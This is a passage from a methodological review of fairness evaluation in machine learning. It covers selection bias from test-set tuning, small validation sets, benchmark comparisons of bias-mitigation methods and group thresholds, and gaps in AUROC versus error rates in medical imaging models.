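The largest loss appears in a study of automated tuning. *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) presents Fairband, a search method that trains models with many random hyperparameter settings on a small share of the data, keeps the best third, trains those on more data, and repeats. Fairband ranks models by a weighted average of predictive performance and a fairness score, both measured on validation data. The fairness score runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means that the groups have equal true positive rates (or equal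 false positive rates, depending on the task).

Cruz and colleagues compared Fairband with Hyperband, a similar search that considers only predictive performance. They ran each method 15 times per dataset. The last column below is the improvement over Hyperband on the test set divided by the improvement on the validation set.

| Dataset | Validation fairness, Hyperband and Fairband | Test fairness, Hyperband and Fairband | Share of the improvement that survived |
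|---|---|---|---|
| Donors Choose (school funding) | 28.8 and 97.9 | 34.7 and 87.3 | 76% |
| Adult | 53.2 and 95.6 | 53.3 and 93.9 | 96% |
| COMPAS | 17.7 and 97.0 | 24.1 and 41.6 | 22% |
| Bank account fraud | 40.7 and 69.7 | 43.9 and 74.9 | All of it |

COMPAS is the smallest of these datasets, by about a factor of ten. Cruz and colleagues also set the threshold on COMPAS to flag only 2% of the people who did not reoffend. A validation set with 650 such people would then have 13 false positives, divided among the racial groups. A search through many models can easily find one where those 13 happen to be evenly distributed.

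Suppose the fairness score is the lower of two groups' false positive rates as a percentage of the higher. If the groups were equally large and had the same true rate, with 13 false positives between them, chance alone would make the score average about 66 rather than 100. The test score of 41.6 therefore probably understates how fair the chosen models were, and the 97.0 overstates it.

Other searches in the same experiment suggest that selection caused most of the drop on COMPAS. Hyperband, which selected models without considering fairness, had a higher fairness score on the test set than on the validation set. The score of a random search that also left out fairness fell only from 29.0 to 25.8. When Cruz and colleagues included fairness in the random search, its score fell from 77.2 to 40.7. Fairband compared 206 trained models in each full round, while the random search had a budget for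 about 24 in total. Fairband scored 20 points higher than the fairness-aware random search on the validation set, but the difference was less than one point on the test set. The calculation for the best of many settings predicts this, because a larger search mostly finds luckier models when the cells are small.

These losses give an indirect estimate of how much tuning on the test set inflates reported scores, because a researcher who selects models on the test set and reports the result is reporting the equivalent of a validation score. In the Fairband experiment, that researcher would have reported 97.0 instead of 41.6 on COMPAS. The difference on Adult would have been much smaller, 95.6 instead of 93.9. The estimate depends on the number of candidates and the metric, so it can't be used to correct a published benchmark such as Friedler and colleagues'.

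Scores can drop from validation to test even on large datasets. A version of Fairband that gave performance and fairness fixed, equal weights scored 94.2 for fairness on Adult's validation set and 79.0 on its test set, while precision fell from 91.9 to 79.7.

### Smaller validation sets

*FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2022) varies the size of the validation set. Its method estimates how each training example affects the gaps between groups on the validation set, reweights the examples to reduce those gaps, and retrains the model. Only the validation set needs group labels. The paper tests the method on two photo datasets. On FairFace, the model predicts gender and the groups are Black and white people. On CelebA, it predicts blond hair and the groups are men and women.

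| Share of the validation set used | Equal opportunity difference, FairFace | Equal opportunity difference, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.1 points | 49.8 points |
| 100% | 1.1 points | 31.5 points |
| 50% | 1.5 points | 39.8 points |
| 25% | 1.3 points | 37.5 points |
| 10% | 3.0 points | 47.5 points |

With a tenth of the validation data, the method kept about 60% of its improvement on FairFace but only 12% on CelebA. Accuracy was also lower than with the full validation set, by 1.1 points on FairFace and 2.2 points on CelebA.

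The small number of blond men probably explains why results suffered more on CelebA. Only 1,749 of its roughly 200,000 images show blond men. The official validation set holds about a tenth of the images, so it includes about 175 of them, and a tenth of that set includes about 18. With 18 images, a true positive rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, which is too large to reliably measure the gap that the method is meant to remove.

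The test set has only roughly 180 blond men, so results for this group are uncertain by about 4 points. The difference between 39.8 and 37.5 is within that uncertainty, but the rise from 31.5 to 47.5 is too large to be explained by test noise alone. Wang and colleagues used the validation set both to compute the weights and to tune the method, so the experiment does not show which of these needs more data.

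### Thresholds chosen for accuracy alone

Researchers often choose one threshold for everyone by maximizing accuracy, then measure fairness. *FairGridSearch* (Ma, Ermakova and Fabian, 2024) tested how the choice of threshold affects fairness by combining six kinds of classifier, nine ways of reducing bias and five thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, which gave 930 models for each of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. In two of the datasets, fairness results varied most at the thresholds with the highest accuracy.

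One likely reason is that an extreme threshold gives nearly everyone the same decision, so the groups have similar rates but the classifier makes many errors.

Delaney and colleagues found a related problem on Adult. When they moved the thresholds of existing fairness methods to improve balanced accuracy, the demographic parity gap grew. Researchers who adjust the threshold for performance need to apply the fairness constraint at the same time, or at least measure the gap again afterwards.

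Ma and colleagues also tune on the test set. They use ten-fold cross-validation, scoring each model at every threshold on the held-out fold and averaging the results across folds. They then recommend the model with the best average and report that same average as its result. For German Credit, the recommended model has an equal opportunity difference of 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points.

The dataset is far too small to establish a gap this small. The smaller group has 201 good loans and the larger one 499. With a true positive rate of 0.7 in both groups, the standard error of the gap over the whole dataset is 3.8 points, more than a hundred times the reported value. If none of the 930 models had a true gap and their errors were independent, about six would come that close to zero by chance. The recommended model may well be fairer than most, but its reported gap is not a usable estimate.

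### Choosing models with and without group labels

A validation set can reveal differences between groups only if the rule for selecting settings takes groups into account. *Just Train Twice* (2021) compares two rules on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds can mislead a classifier. One rule selects the settings with the highest average accuracy on the validation set, and the other uses the worst-performing group's accuracy. The training methods compared were all designed to help the worst group without using group labels in training, but tuning for average accuracy sharply reduced their test accuracy for that group. That rule favoured longer training and weaker regularization, both of which let a model fit its training data more closely.

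A tuning rule can work well without including the gap between groups. In simulations, *Joint Fairness Model with Applications to Risk Predictions for Under-represented Populations* (2021) compares several rules for choosing settings by cross-validation. Averaging performance over groups, so that a small group counts as much as a large one, led to better test results than averaging over all people. It also did better than subtracting the disparity between groups from the group average. Noise may explain this, since a difference between two groups is harder to measure than their average.

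Group labels are often missing because collecting them is expensive or legally difficult. Two methods replace them with the behaviour of an ordinary classifier. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) uses a deliberately biased classifier and sorts validation examples by their true label and its prediction. With two classes, this gives four cells. The selection rule is the average accuracy over the cells,

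(1/4) × (accuracy in cell 1 + accuracy in cell 2 + accuracy in cell 3 + accuracy in cell 4),

or the accuracy in the worst cell, which worked better for tasks with few classes.

*Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) proposes a method called Antigone. It treats the people whom an ordinary classifier gets wrong as the disadvantaged group and those it gets right as the advantaged group. These substitutes are inaccurate, but under certain assumptions the measured gap is proportional to the true one. If 20% of the supposedly advantaged people and 30% of the supposedly disadvantaged people belong to the other group, then

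measured gap = (1 − 0.2 − 0.3) × true gap,

so a true gap of 10 points appears as 5. The ranking of models stays the same, which is all that selection requires. However, the sampling error does not shrink along with the gap, so researchers need about four times as many people to distinguish two models as reliably as with true labels.

Proportionality also requires the misassigned people to be typical of their real group, which is a demanding assumption when the substitutes come from a classifier's errors. If a researcher uses Antigone to tune a model that closely resembles the ordinary classifier, the two will reject many of the same qualified people, and Antigone will label those people as disadvantaged. The measured equal opportunity difference will then be large even if the model treats the real groups equally. Researchers without group labels can use such a score to choose settings, but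 they still need group labels in the test set to report a gap between actual groups.

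## Comparisons of many methods under one protocol

Papers that propose a fairness method usually report that it beats older ones. Differences in splits and tuning alone can produce such a result, so testing the claim requires giving every method the same data and a comparable amount of tuning. Several teams have run large comparisons of this kind, and many of the claimed differences between methods shrink or reverse in them. The best-supported result favours one of the oldest and simplest methods, which gives each group its own threshold.

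### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt tested whether preprocessing and inprocessing methods improve on the group thresholds that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. They used four ordinary learners: logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence. They combined these with two preprocessing methods (learned fair representations and a method that removes correlations between features and group) and three inprocessing methods (exponentiated gradient, a related grid search, and gradient boosting with fairness constraints). This gave 20 combinations, including the ordinary learners on their own. They trained each combination with 50 random settings, for a total of 1,000 models per experiment.

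There were eleven experiments and so 11,000 models. Ten used the five folktables tasks, once with the four largest racial groups and once with only the two largest. The last used a US survey of medical spending, with 49,075 records, to predict who uses medical services heavily. For each folktables task, Cruz and Hardt used the 60/20/20 split described earlier and went through four steps:

1. Train the 1,000 models on the training data.
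2. On the validation data, give every model the group thresholds that maximize its accuracy, with no fairness constraint, and pick the most accurate model.
3. Still on the validation data, find that model's most accurate thresholds for each limit on the equalized odds difference, starting from zero and rising one percentage point at a time.
4. On the test data, measure the accuracy and equalized odds difference of all 1,000 original models, and of the chosen model at every limit.

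Fairness plays no part in choosing the model. If group thresholds are as good as any other method, this model with group thresholds should be at least as accurate as every other model with the same gap.

### Two errors in earlier comparisons

According to Cruz and Hardt, earlier papers often made group thresholds look worse than they are in two ways. One was to compare methods that used unequal base models, for example a new method built on a strong learner and thresholds applied to a weaker one. The new method could then win because its scores were more accurate, even if it was no better at reducing unfairness.

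Other studies compared methods that enforce fairness to different degrees. Preprocessing and inprocessing methods usually leave some gap between groups, while the common software for group thresholds forces the gap to zero. Closing the last few points can reduce accuracy a lot, so a method that leaves a gap of 5 points can more easily stay accurate.

To correct the unequal strictness, Cruz and Hardt wrote software that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap r. For each group, it picks an achievable pair of false and true positive rates, randomizing some decisions if necessary, to minimize overall error while keeping any two groups within r of each other on both rates. The problem is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, and usually takes seconds to solve.

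#### Unprocessing

They correct for unequal base models with a method called unprocessing, which takes a classifier that satisfies a fairness constraint, keeps its scores, and replaces its thresholds with those that maximize accuracy in each group. This reverses the usual postprocessing and lets researchers compare the quality of the underlying scores.

Suppose a fairness method sorts 200 loan applicants into three score levels.

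| Score | A, repaid | A, did not repay | B, repaid | B, did not repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| Medium | 10 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 10 | 40 | 4 | 64 |

The method accepts everyone with a high or medium score. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, so the equalized odds difference is zero. The method makes 40 errors, so its accuracy is 80%.

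We unprocess the method by considering each group's medium scores separately. In group A, 10 of the 15 people with medium scores repaid, so accepting them is the better choice. In group B, only 4 of 12 did, and rejecting all 12 reduces errors by four. Accuracy rises to 82%, and the equalized odds difference rises to 0.2 because group B's true positive rate falls to 0.6.

Now suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 85.5% and a gap of 0.2 on the same people.

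| | Accuracy with a gap of 0.2 | Accuracy with no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness method | 82% (after unprocessing) | 80% (as published) |
| Ordinary model | 85.5% (as published) | 83.5% (after postprocessing) |

Comparing only the published versions would show a tradeoff, with one model more accurate and the other fairer. At equal gaps, the ordinary model is more accurate both times. The last figure is specific to this example, and better scores do not guarantee such a result in general. Cruz and Hardt investigated whether the order of two models usually stays the same at every gap.

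Unprocessing barely changes ordinary models because ordinary training tends to produce scores that are roughly calibrated in every group. If scores are calibrated, 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have a positive label, for example. Accepting someone with score s is then wrong with probability 1 − s, and rejecting them is wrong with probability s. If both errors count equally, accepting is better whenever s is above 0.5, whatever the person's group. A shared threshold is therefore already close to the most accurate choice.

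### The result, and how far it goes

In all eleven experiments, the most accurate model, with its thresholds adjusted, matched (within a 95% confidence interval) or beat every other model at every level of fairness. On the folktables tasks, the most accurate model always used gradient boosting.

On three of the five main tasks, however, that model came from a fairness method. For commuting time and employment, it was gradient boosting trained on data with the group correlations removed, and for address changes, it was the grid search. Cruz and Hardt take this to mean that these methods found more accurate scores, possibly because some use much more computing time. Exponentiated gradient, for example, took about ten times as long to train as plain gradient boosting. In practice, this favors applying group thresholds to the most accurate model available, whether or not it came from a fairness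 method.

Some experiments started with much less unfairness than others. On the income task, the most accurate model had an equalized odds difference of 0.38 with four racial groups and 0.16 with two. On the employment and address-change tasks with two groups, the difference was below 0.01 before any correction, so those two experiments could hardly separate good methods from bad ones.

The medical survey adds less evidence than its size suggests. Its test data came from a different survey panel, which helps test whether thresholds carry over to new people. But its confidence intervals were the widest of all, and wide intervals make many methods appear to match. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that scores may be further from ideal on smaller datasets, and that thresholds might then work less well.

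The result has a theoretical explanation. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a model's scores are close to the true probabilities given everything known about each person, group-specific thresholds on those scores are close to optimal among all classifiers with equal error rates. Other researchers have constructed cases in which this fails for particular losses or restricted types of model. No such case appeared among the 11,000 models, perhaps because gradient boosting predicts probabilities well on large tables.

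### Frontiers selected on test data

Large comparisons often summarize each method by its Pareto frontier. Researchers train many versions of a method, measure them all on the test data, and draw a line through those that no other version beats on both accuracy and fairness. This is a form of test-set tuning, because the versions on the line are selected by their test results. A version can be on the frontier because it is good or because it happened to do well on this test set.

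In Cruz and Hardt's plots of methods built on gradient boosting, the frontier for each method other than group thresholds runs through the best of up to 50 models, apparently chosen by their test results. The frontier for group thresholds comes from one model chosen on validation data. This difference favours the other methods, but group thresholds still matched or beat them, so correcting the bias would strengthen the paper's conclusion.

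The bias is also small on most of these datasets. The income task has about 320,000 people in its test set, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. The best of 50 equally good models with independent errors would look 0.16 points too accurate. On the medical survey's 15,675 test records, the same calculation gives 0.7 points, which is large enough to affect a close comparison. Real models make similar errors, so both figures are upper estimates.

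Researchers can easily make a fair frontier by selecting the versions on validation data and plotting only those versions' test results. Some points will then lie slightly behind others, as in a separate set of comparisons for which Cruz and Hardt selected models this way.

Tradeoff curves computed on test data are still in use. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) splits its data 80/20 into training and test sets, repeats each experiment with ten seeds, and varies the permitted unfairness over 9 to 11 values to trace a curve for each method. Such a curve is unbiased if it includes every value, but picking its best point and reporting it as the method's performance introduces bias.

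### One setting for everyone, or tuning for everyone

To make methods comparable, Han and colleagues used the same neural network, optimizer and learning rate for every inprocessing method in their benchmark, *FFB*. The batch size (the number of examples processed at once) depends only on the dataset. Only the strength of the fairness penalty varies. They ran 45,079 experiments and concluded that the HSIC method gives the best overall tradeoff between accuracy and fairness, although it did less well on images.

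HSIC stands for Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence. The method compares pairs of people in a training batch and adds a penalty if people in the same group tend to get similar predictions. Other methods include DiffDP, which penalizes the gap in average scores between groups; Prejudice Remover, which penalizes the information that predictions carry about the group; and two methods that train the model against a second network that predicts the group.

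In *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024), Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues reran the benchmark's code on seven tabular datasets with seven settings for each. On Adult, they varied the batch size (128, 1,024 or 4,096), the learning rate (from 0.001 to 0.1) and the number of hidden layers (one, two or four). They also used three penalty strengths per method and several random seeds.

HSIC no longer had a clear lead, and DiffDP and Prejudice Remover matched or beat it on Adult under some settings. With the largest batches and the highest learning rate, most of the previously good methods failed to train properly, while the two adversarial methods, which had been unremarkable elsewhere, gave good fairness results.

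Even with the benchmark's own settings, HSIC was not consistently the best method on COMPAS or German Credit. Training on these small datasets uses batches of only 32 people, which contain few pairs to compare, so the dependence estimate is noisy. Han and colleagues had combined results across mostly large datasets, which hid this weakness.

Ganesh and colleagues also suggest that LAFTR, one of the adversarial methods, did unusually well on COMPAS because COMPAS has the fewest input features after preparation. This explanation is less convincing, because Han and colleagues list 405 features for COMPAS and 101 for Adult.

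#### How much of the agreement is luck?

Ganesh and colleagues then kept only the runs on each method's Pareto frontier and found that several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and that all seven were competitive on German Credit. They do not describe a validation set, and the code they reused divides data only into training and test sets, so they appear to have selected the frontiers on test data. The candidate runs also used different random seeds, so a run could be on the frontier because of a lucky seed.

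How much this matters depends on the dataset. In the ten trials described earlier, Han and colleagues also recorded an ordinary classifier's demographic parity difference. The average difference happened to be almost the same for Adult by race and German Credit by age. Ganesh and colleagues used the same attributes.

| | Average gap | Standard deviation | Expected smallest gap in 21 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
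| German Credit, age | 12.2 points | 6.0 points | about 1 point |
| Adult, race | 12.2 points | 0.7 points | about 11 points |

The last column assumes 21 independent runs (seven settings times three penalty strengths) with normally distributed results. On German Credit, a classifier with no fairness method could appear almost perfectly fair if researchers kept only its fairest run, so seven fairness methods would probably all look competitive there. On Adult, chance explains very little, so the finding that DiffDP, Prejudice Remover and HSIC have similarly good frontiers is much more credible.

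If several methods really are tied, users can choose between them on other grounds, such as training time or the consistency of their predictions. On a large census dataset, DiffDP trained in just under 7 minutes and HSIC in about 10. Ganesh and colleagues also measured the share of people who get different predictions from similarly accurate versions of the same method. On Adult, the share was 17% for ordinary training, 28% for HSIC and 47% for one of the adversarial methods.

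#### The case for each side

Han and colleagues make a good case for a uniform setting. When each paper prepares its data and trains its models differently, nobody can tell whether a better result comes from the method or from the extra work its inventors did. A fixed setting removes this difference, takes less computation and prevents anyone from choosing a lucky configuration after seeing the test results. It also shows how well a method works without careful tuning, which matters to people who cannot retrain a large model many times.

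But any uniform setting favors some methods over others. A batch size of 4,096, for example, helps a method that compares pairs. Ganesh and colleagues argue that a benchmark should compare the best version of each method, because people usually tune a model before using it.

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven image datasets and found that using the same settings for every method and dataset can make comparisons unfair. The choice of optimizer and learning rate affected both accuracy and fairness, while batch size and network depth mattered less. Most methods designed for fairness did not reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary model. Combining standard image alterations to make the training examples more varied improved fairness without reducing accuracy.

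Their rule for choosing models also gave the fairness methods some advantage. They picked the ordinary model whose accuracy in each of two groups was closest to the best observed for that group. For each fairness method, they looked first for versions that were more accurate in both groups, and took the one with the smallest gap. Most fairness methods still did not do clearly better, which makes the finding more persuasive.

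Tuning can also skew a comparison, because a method that gets more trials than the others has more chances to score well by luck. The fairest design gives every method the same number of trials and selects among them on validation data. Cruz and Hardt came close to this with 50 random settings per combination. Using a single fixed setting or picking the best of many test results is not a good substitute. On a dataset as small as German Credit, even a careful design may be unable to show which method is better.

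### Differences that a common split cannot remove

Two methods can share a split and a tuning budget but still solve different problems. Defrance and colleagues built *ABCFair* to study this, and used it to compare ten methods under seven fairness definitions, three ways of forming groups and two types of output, with five seeds and splits.

The format of the groups can change the result by a factor of ten. Defrance and colleagues measured the demographic parity violation of an ordinary neural network on the public health insurance task. They again measured it relative to the overall average, but computed it from scores instead of decisions.

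| How the groups are formed | Violation |
|---|---|
| Two groups, advantaged and disadvantaged | 0.046 |
| Sex, age and race considered one at a time, worst case reported | 0.17 |
| Every combination of sex, age and race | 0.48 |

The last figure cannot be smaller than the one above it, because a group's average is a weighted average of its subgroups' averages. If women as a whole are 10% below the overall average, at least one subgroup of women must be 10% or more below it. Some methods accept only two groups, so a paper that tests one may report a violation of 0.046 where another paper would report 0.48 for the same model.

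Not every method can target every fairness definition, so the choice of definition affects the comparison. Prejudice Remover, for instance, targets demographic parity and cannot be set to equal opportunity instead, so a benchmark that scores it on equal opportunity is measuring a side effect. In Defrance and colleagues' experiments, it still did well on equal opportunity, while most of the preprocessing methods struggled to meet the strict limits.

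#### Scores or decisions

The ranking of methods can reverse depending on whether they output decisions or scores. Some users need a yes-or-no decision, while others, such as a judge who consults a risk score before deciding, need the score itself. Defrance and colleagues evaluated decisions by accuracy and scores by the ranking measure that Lotfinia and colleagues used, reported here in percent.

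The ordinary network scored 81.2% for ranking. One in-processing method that adjusts scores directly matched that figure at every fairness limit tested, while Cruz and Hardt's group thresholds dropped to about 69%. The order was different for yes-or-no decisions. When sex, age and race each had to meet the strictest limit, group thresholds were 77.5% accurate, compared with 78.8% for the ordinary network. Exponentiated gradient was the only other method to meet this limit, and it was 49.6% accurate.

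Part of the drop for thresholds is probably due to the measure. A yes-or-no output puts people into only two ranks, so it loses all finer distinctions between them, however good the original scores were. Its ranking score equals the average of its true positive and true negative rates. Cruz and Hardt's conclusion is therefore about decisions, and is not a reason to prefer group thresholds when the user needs a fair score.

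The protocol in *ABCFair* has weaknesses. Defrance and colleagues chose the network's settings on validation data for the ordinary model only and used them for every method, which Tan and colleagues criticize. Defrance and colleagues also fitted the group thresholds on training data, which can make the thresholds badly wrong if the model has memorized that data. For each fairness limit, they reported the best-performing penalty strength among those that met the limit on the test data. This last choice should matter little for large groups, because there are more than a million records.

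#### Which labels count as the truth

Most benchmarks train and test on the same kind of label, even if those labels are biased. Defrance and colleagues also used a dataset of 856 pupils with two labels each: whether the pupil succeeded, and whether volunteers who saw some facts about the pupil predicted success. They trained every method on the volunteers' predictions.

When they tested on the guesses too, fairer models were less accurate, as usual. When they tested on the pupils' real results, fairer models were more accurate, and the methods that had seemed to offer the best tradeoff did worse. This reversal may occur because copying the volunteers' prejudices raises a model's measured accuracy in the first test but lowers it in the second. The dataset is small, so the exact order of the methods is uncertain.

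### Forty-four datasets

Most of these comparisons use few datasets, so their rankings might depend on which datasets the researchers picked. Simson and colleagues tested this with the 44 datasets in *FairGround*. They combined each dataset with its available protected attributes, separately or in pairs, to get 136 scenarios. On each scenario, they ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression with five seeds and splits, which produced 5,440 models (136 × 8 × 5).

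A large share of the differences between the methods and the ordinary model, in both performance and fairness, were at most 0.01. The larger differences usually showed the familiar tradeoff of better fairness with worse performance.

The ranking of the methods varied considerably between scenarios, and none was consistently the best. Learned fair representations, grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but learned fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model, and adversarial debiasing often lost a lot of predictive performance. Each of the seven methods had the smallest gap in true positive rates on at least one of the 44 datasets, but three of them never did on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit.

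It is tempting to conclude that each method suits some kind of dataset, but chance could produce the same pattern. If seven methods were equally good and luck decided the winner on each dataset, the probability that a particular method would never win is

(6/7)^44 ≈ 0.001.

So every method would almost certainly win at least once. Some of the datasets are also tiny, with as few as 118 records. When many differences are below 0.01, a ranking can change completely without any meaningful change in performance.

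Simson and colleagues did find some evidence of real patterns. They trained models to predict how well each method worked from properties of the dataset, and the models explained a substantial part of the variation. The most useful property for predicting changes in the true positive rate gap was how easily the protected attribute could be guessed from the other features.

Simson and colleagues describe no tuning or validation set, so the ranks may partly reflect default settings. Their description of the postprocessing method refers to Hardt and colleagues' group thresholds, but a table of results lists a different method, calibrated equalized odds. Both problems limit what the experiment can add to the debate about thresholds. Their "equalized odds difference" also covers only true positive rates, which makes it an equal opportunity difference.

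### Rankings that hold across benchmarks

Cruz and Hardt tested exponentiated gradient on the public health insurance task, as did Defrance and colleagues. With gradient boosting, it was one of the two best inprocessing methods. With a neural network, its accuracy was no higher than 72.3% in the main results for decisions, well below the ordinary network's 78.8%. The ranking of inprocessing methods evidently depends on the base model and its settings, so HSIC's first place in *FFB* might also change with a different model or settings.

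Cruz and Hardt found that learned fair representations could produce small gaps, but only with a large loss of accuracy. In *ABCFair*, the method's ranking score was only 63.0%, compared with 81.2% for the ordinary network. Its good ranks in *FairGround* are consistent with these results if they come mainly from the fairness metrics, because a model that gives nearly everyone the same decision also has a small gap.

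Group thresholds have the strongest record, at least for yes-or-no decisions on large tabular datasets. They can also be set without access to the training process. Narla points out that preprocessing and inprocessing need this access, which an organization that buys its model from a vendor may not have. But thresholds require knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, which Defrance and colleagues note is often infeasible. When the group is unknown, only the other methods can be used, and the benchmarks give conflicting results on how those compare.

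Small datasets such as German Credit do not support any ranking, because the noise is as large as the differences between methods. Cruz and Hardt make no claim about images or text. Their explanation depends on scores that are close to the true probabilities, which gradient boosting can plausibly achieve with a few dozen columns of census data. Their experiments do not test whether a neural network comes close enough on photographs.

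## Evidence from medical imaging models

Medical imaging benchmarks have the same problems as tabular ones, and some new ones. Many datasets contain several images of each patient, and some studies combine hospitals that treat different kinds of people. The threshold also has direct clinical consequences, because it sets the balance between missing sick patients and flagging healthy ones, which doctors call the operating point.

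### Splitting by patient

MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest radiographs from a Boston hospital, has about four images per patient in the test set that Lotfinia and colleagues used. Another collection, NIH ChestX-ray14, has about nine. Suppose researchers ignore this and assign a patient's four images to the 60/20/20 sets independently. If one image lands in the test set, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training set is

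1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%.

When a data set is split by image, the same patient can appear in both the training and test data. A network may then recognize the patient, perhaps by a pacemaker or the shape of the ribs, and repeat the diagnosis it learned in training. This inflates the test results, possibly by different amounts for different groups. In Lotfinia and colleagues' test data, Black patients have an average of 4.1 images each and Asian patients 3.1, so a split by image would leak more information about Black patients than about Asian patients.

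Splitting by patient prevents this leak but makes exact stratification harder. A patient may have pneumonia in one image and not in the next, so the same patient belongs to both a positive and a negative cell. The chest radiograph models in this study cover 13 findings, and a split that balances one may unbalance another. If one patient supplies 30 of a group's 100 positive images, a 60/20/20 split can be exact only if that patient goes into the training set, so the assignment is no longer fully random. Lotfinia and colleagues split three of their datasets by patient, and each test set contained 18% to 20% of its dataset's images. Two of their skin image datasets have no patient identifiers, so they split those by image.

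Repeated images of the same patient also make a test set less informative than its size suggests. When Lotfinia and colleagues resampled patients instead of treating every image as independent, the gap expected by chance was typically 2.1 times as large for false positive rates, 1.4 times for true positive rates and 1.2 times for ranking ability. Since error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, about four images gave as much information about false positive rates as one independent image.

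### Equal ranking, unequal error rates

Imaging papers usually report the AUROC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random image without it. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so two groups can have the same AUROC and still have different error rates.

In this example, every score in group B is 0.1 lower than the corresponding score in group A.

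| | Images with the finding | Images without the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.92, 0.84, 0.72, 0.58, 0.36 | 0.66, 0.54, 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 |
| Group B | 0.82, 0.74, 0.62, 0.48, 0.26 | 0.56, 0.44, 0.22, 0.14, 0.06 |

Each group has 25 pairs of one image with the finding and one without. In both groups, the model scores the image with the finding higher in 22 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88 for each. At a shared threshold of 0.5, however, the true positive rate is 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B, and the false positive rate is 0.4 in A and 0.2 in B. A paper could therefore correctly report no gap by comparing AUROCs, or two gaps of 20 percentage points by comparing error rates.

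Lowering group B's threshold to 0.4 makes both rates equal. If the model ranked group B's images less accurately, no threshold could fully solve the problem, and the researchers would need a better model or better data.

### One pattern across many encoders

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether real gaps look like this example. They used 702,206 images from ten public datasets of chest radiographs, skin images and retinal images. They took 13 public encoders, neural networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output for each task. This gave 133 models, 117 of them for chest radiographs (nine encoders times 13 findings). For each model, they set one threshold for everyone on validation data, as described earlier.

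Among the chest radiograph datasets, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert (from Stanford Hospital) include patients' race. The table shows the gaps between racial groups within each hospital, with the gap expected by chance in brackets.

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUROC gap | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median false positive rate gap | 11.8 points (3.8) | 5.9 points (2.9) |
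| Models with a significant false positive rate gap | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |

In MIMIC-CXR, the group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest true positive rate in 60 models, compared with about 29 expected if the two were unrelated. A shift in scores would produce this pattern. Among patients under 40, the models flagged a median of 28% of white patients' images without the finding and 70% of those with it, compared with 13% and 50% for Hispanic patients. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these rates imply an AUROC of 0.78 for white patients and 0.79 for Hispanic patients. The similar AUROCs fit a shift in scores well, although this is only a rough check because the rates are medians over many models.

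There is strong evidence that false positive rates differ, but weaker evidence that the models rank images equally well across groups. In MIMIC-CXR, an AUROC gap typically had to exceed 0.082 to count as significant, even before correction for the number of models tested. Lotfinia and colleagues also shuffled race among patients to remove any real difference, then added noise to the scores of the smallest racial group. When the noise raised the typical AUROC gap to 0.078, the test detected it only 64% of the time. A gap large enough to matter to patients could therefore go unnoticed. No gap in true positive rates was significant in either hospital, although a shift should change those rates too. Such a gap is harder to detect because images with a finding are usually the minority.

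When Lotfinia and colleagues combined the hospitals, however, the AUROC gap between racial groups was significant in 40 of the 117 models. All the Hispanic test patients came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian ones from CheXpert, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. But combining the data also increased statistical power. The median gap was 0.059, almost the same as in MIMIC-CXR alone, while the gap expected by chance was smaller (0.035 compared with 0.046). Some of the 40 gaps may therefore have lost significance within individual hospitals because each has fewer patients.

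The choice of encoder made little difference. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more encoders, some on racially balanced data, and added an untrained one with random weights. None of the resulting 299 models had a significant AUROC gap between races within a hospital, but 259 had a significant false positive rate gap in MIMIC-CXR and 140 in CheXpert. This suggests that the shift comes from the images, the labels or the final classifier. However, all the models were tested on the same patients, so their results are not independent.

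The pattern does not hold for every attribute or type of image. Ranking also differed between age groups, with a significant AUROC gap within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models. For skin and retinal images, neither ranking nor error rates differed significantly by skin type, race or ethnicity, but some of those groups were small.

Lotfinia and colleagues then looked for the same contrast in nine published studies. Only one of 34 AUROC gaps was significant, compared with 36 of 49 gaps in true or false positive rates. Twenty of the AUROC gaps came from one study of abdominal scans whose smallest age group had 75 cases, so the AUROC count is weaker evidence than it appears. Still, the contrast helps explain why papers that measure AUROC often report little unfairness while papers that measure error rates report a lot.

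### The dispute over underdiagnosis

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three datasets with 707,626 images in total. They studied the label "no finding", which means that a radiograph shows none of the listed diseases. A false positive for this label is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy, and they call the rate of these errors the underdiagnosis rate. In MIMIC-CXR, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes.

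In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, a false positive means the opposite, a healthy patient whom the model flags. Hispanic patients had a low false positive rate in that study, but the model also missed more of their findings. The two studies' results for Hispanic patients in MIMIC-CXR are therefore consistent, even though one reports a high false positive rate and the other a low one.

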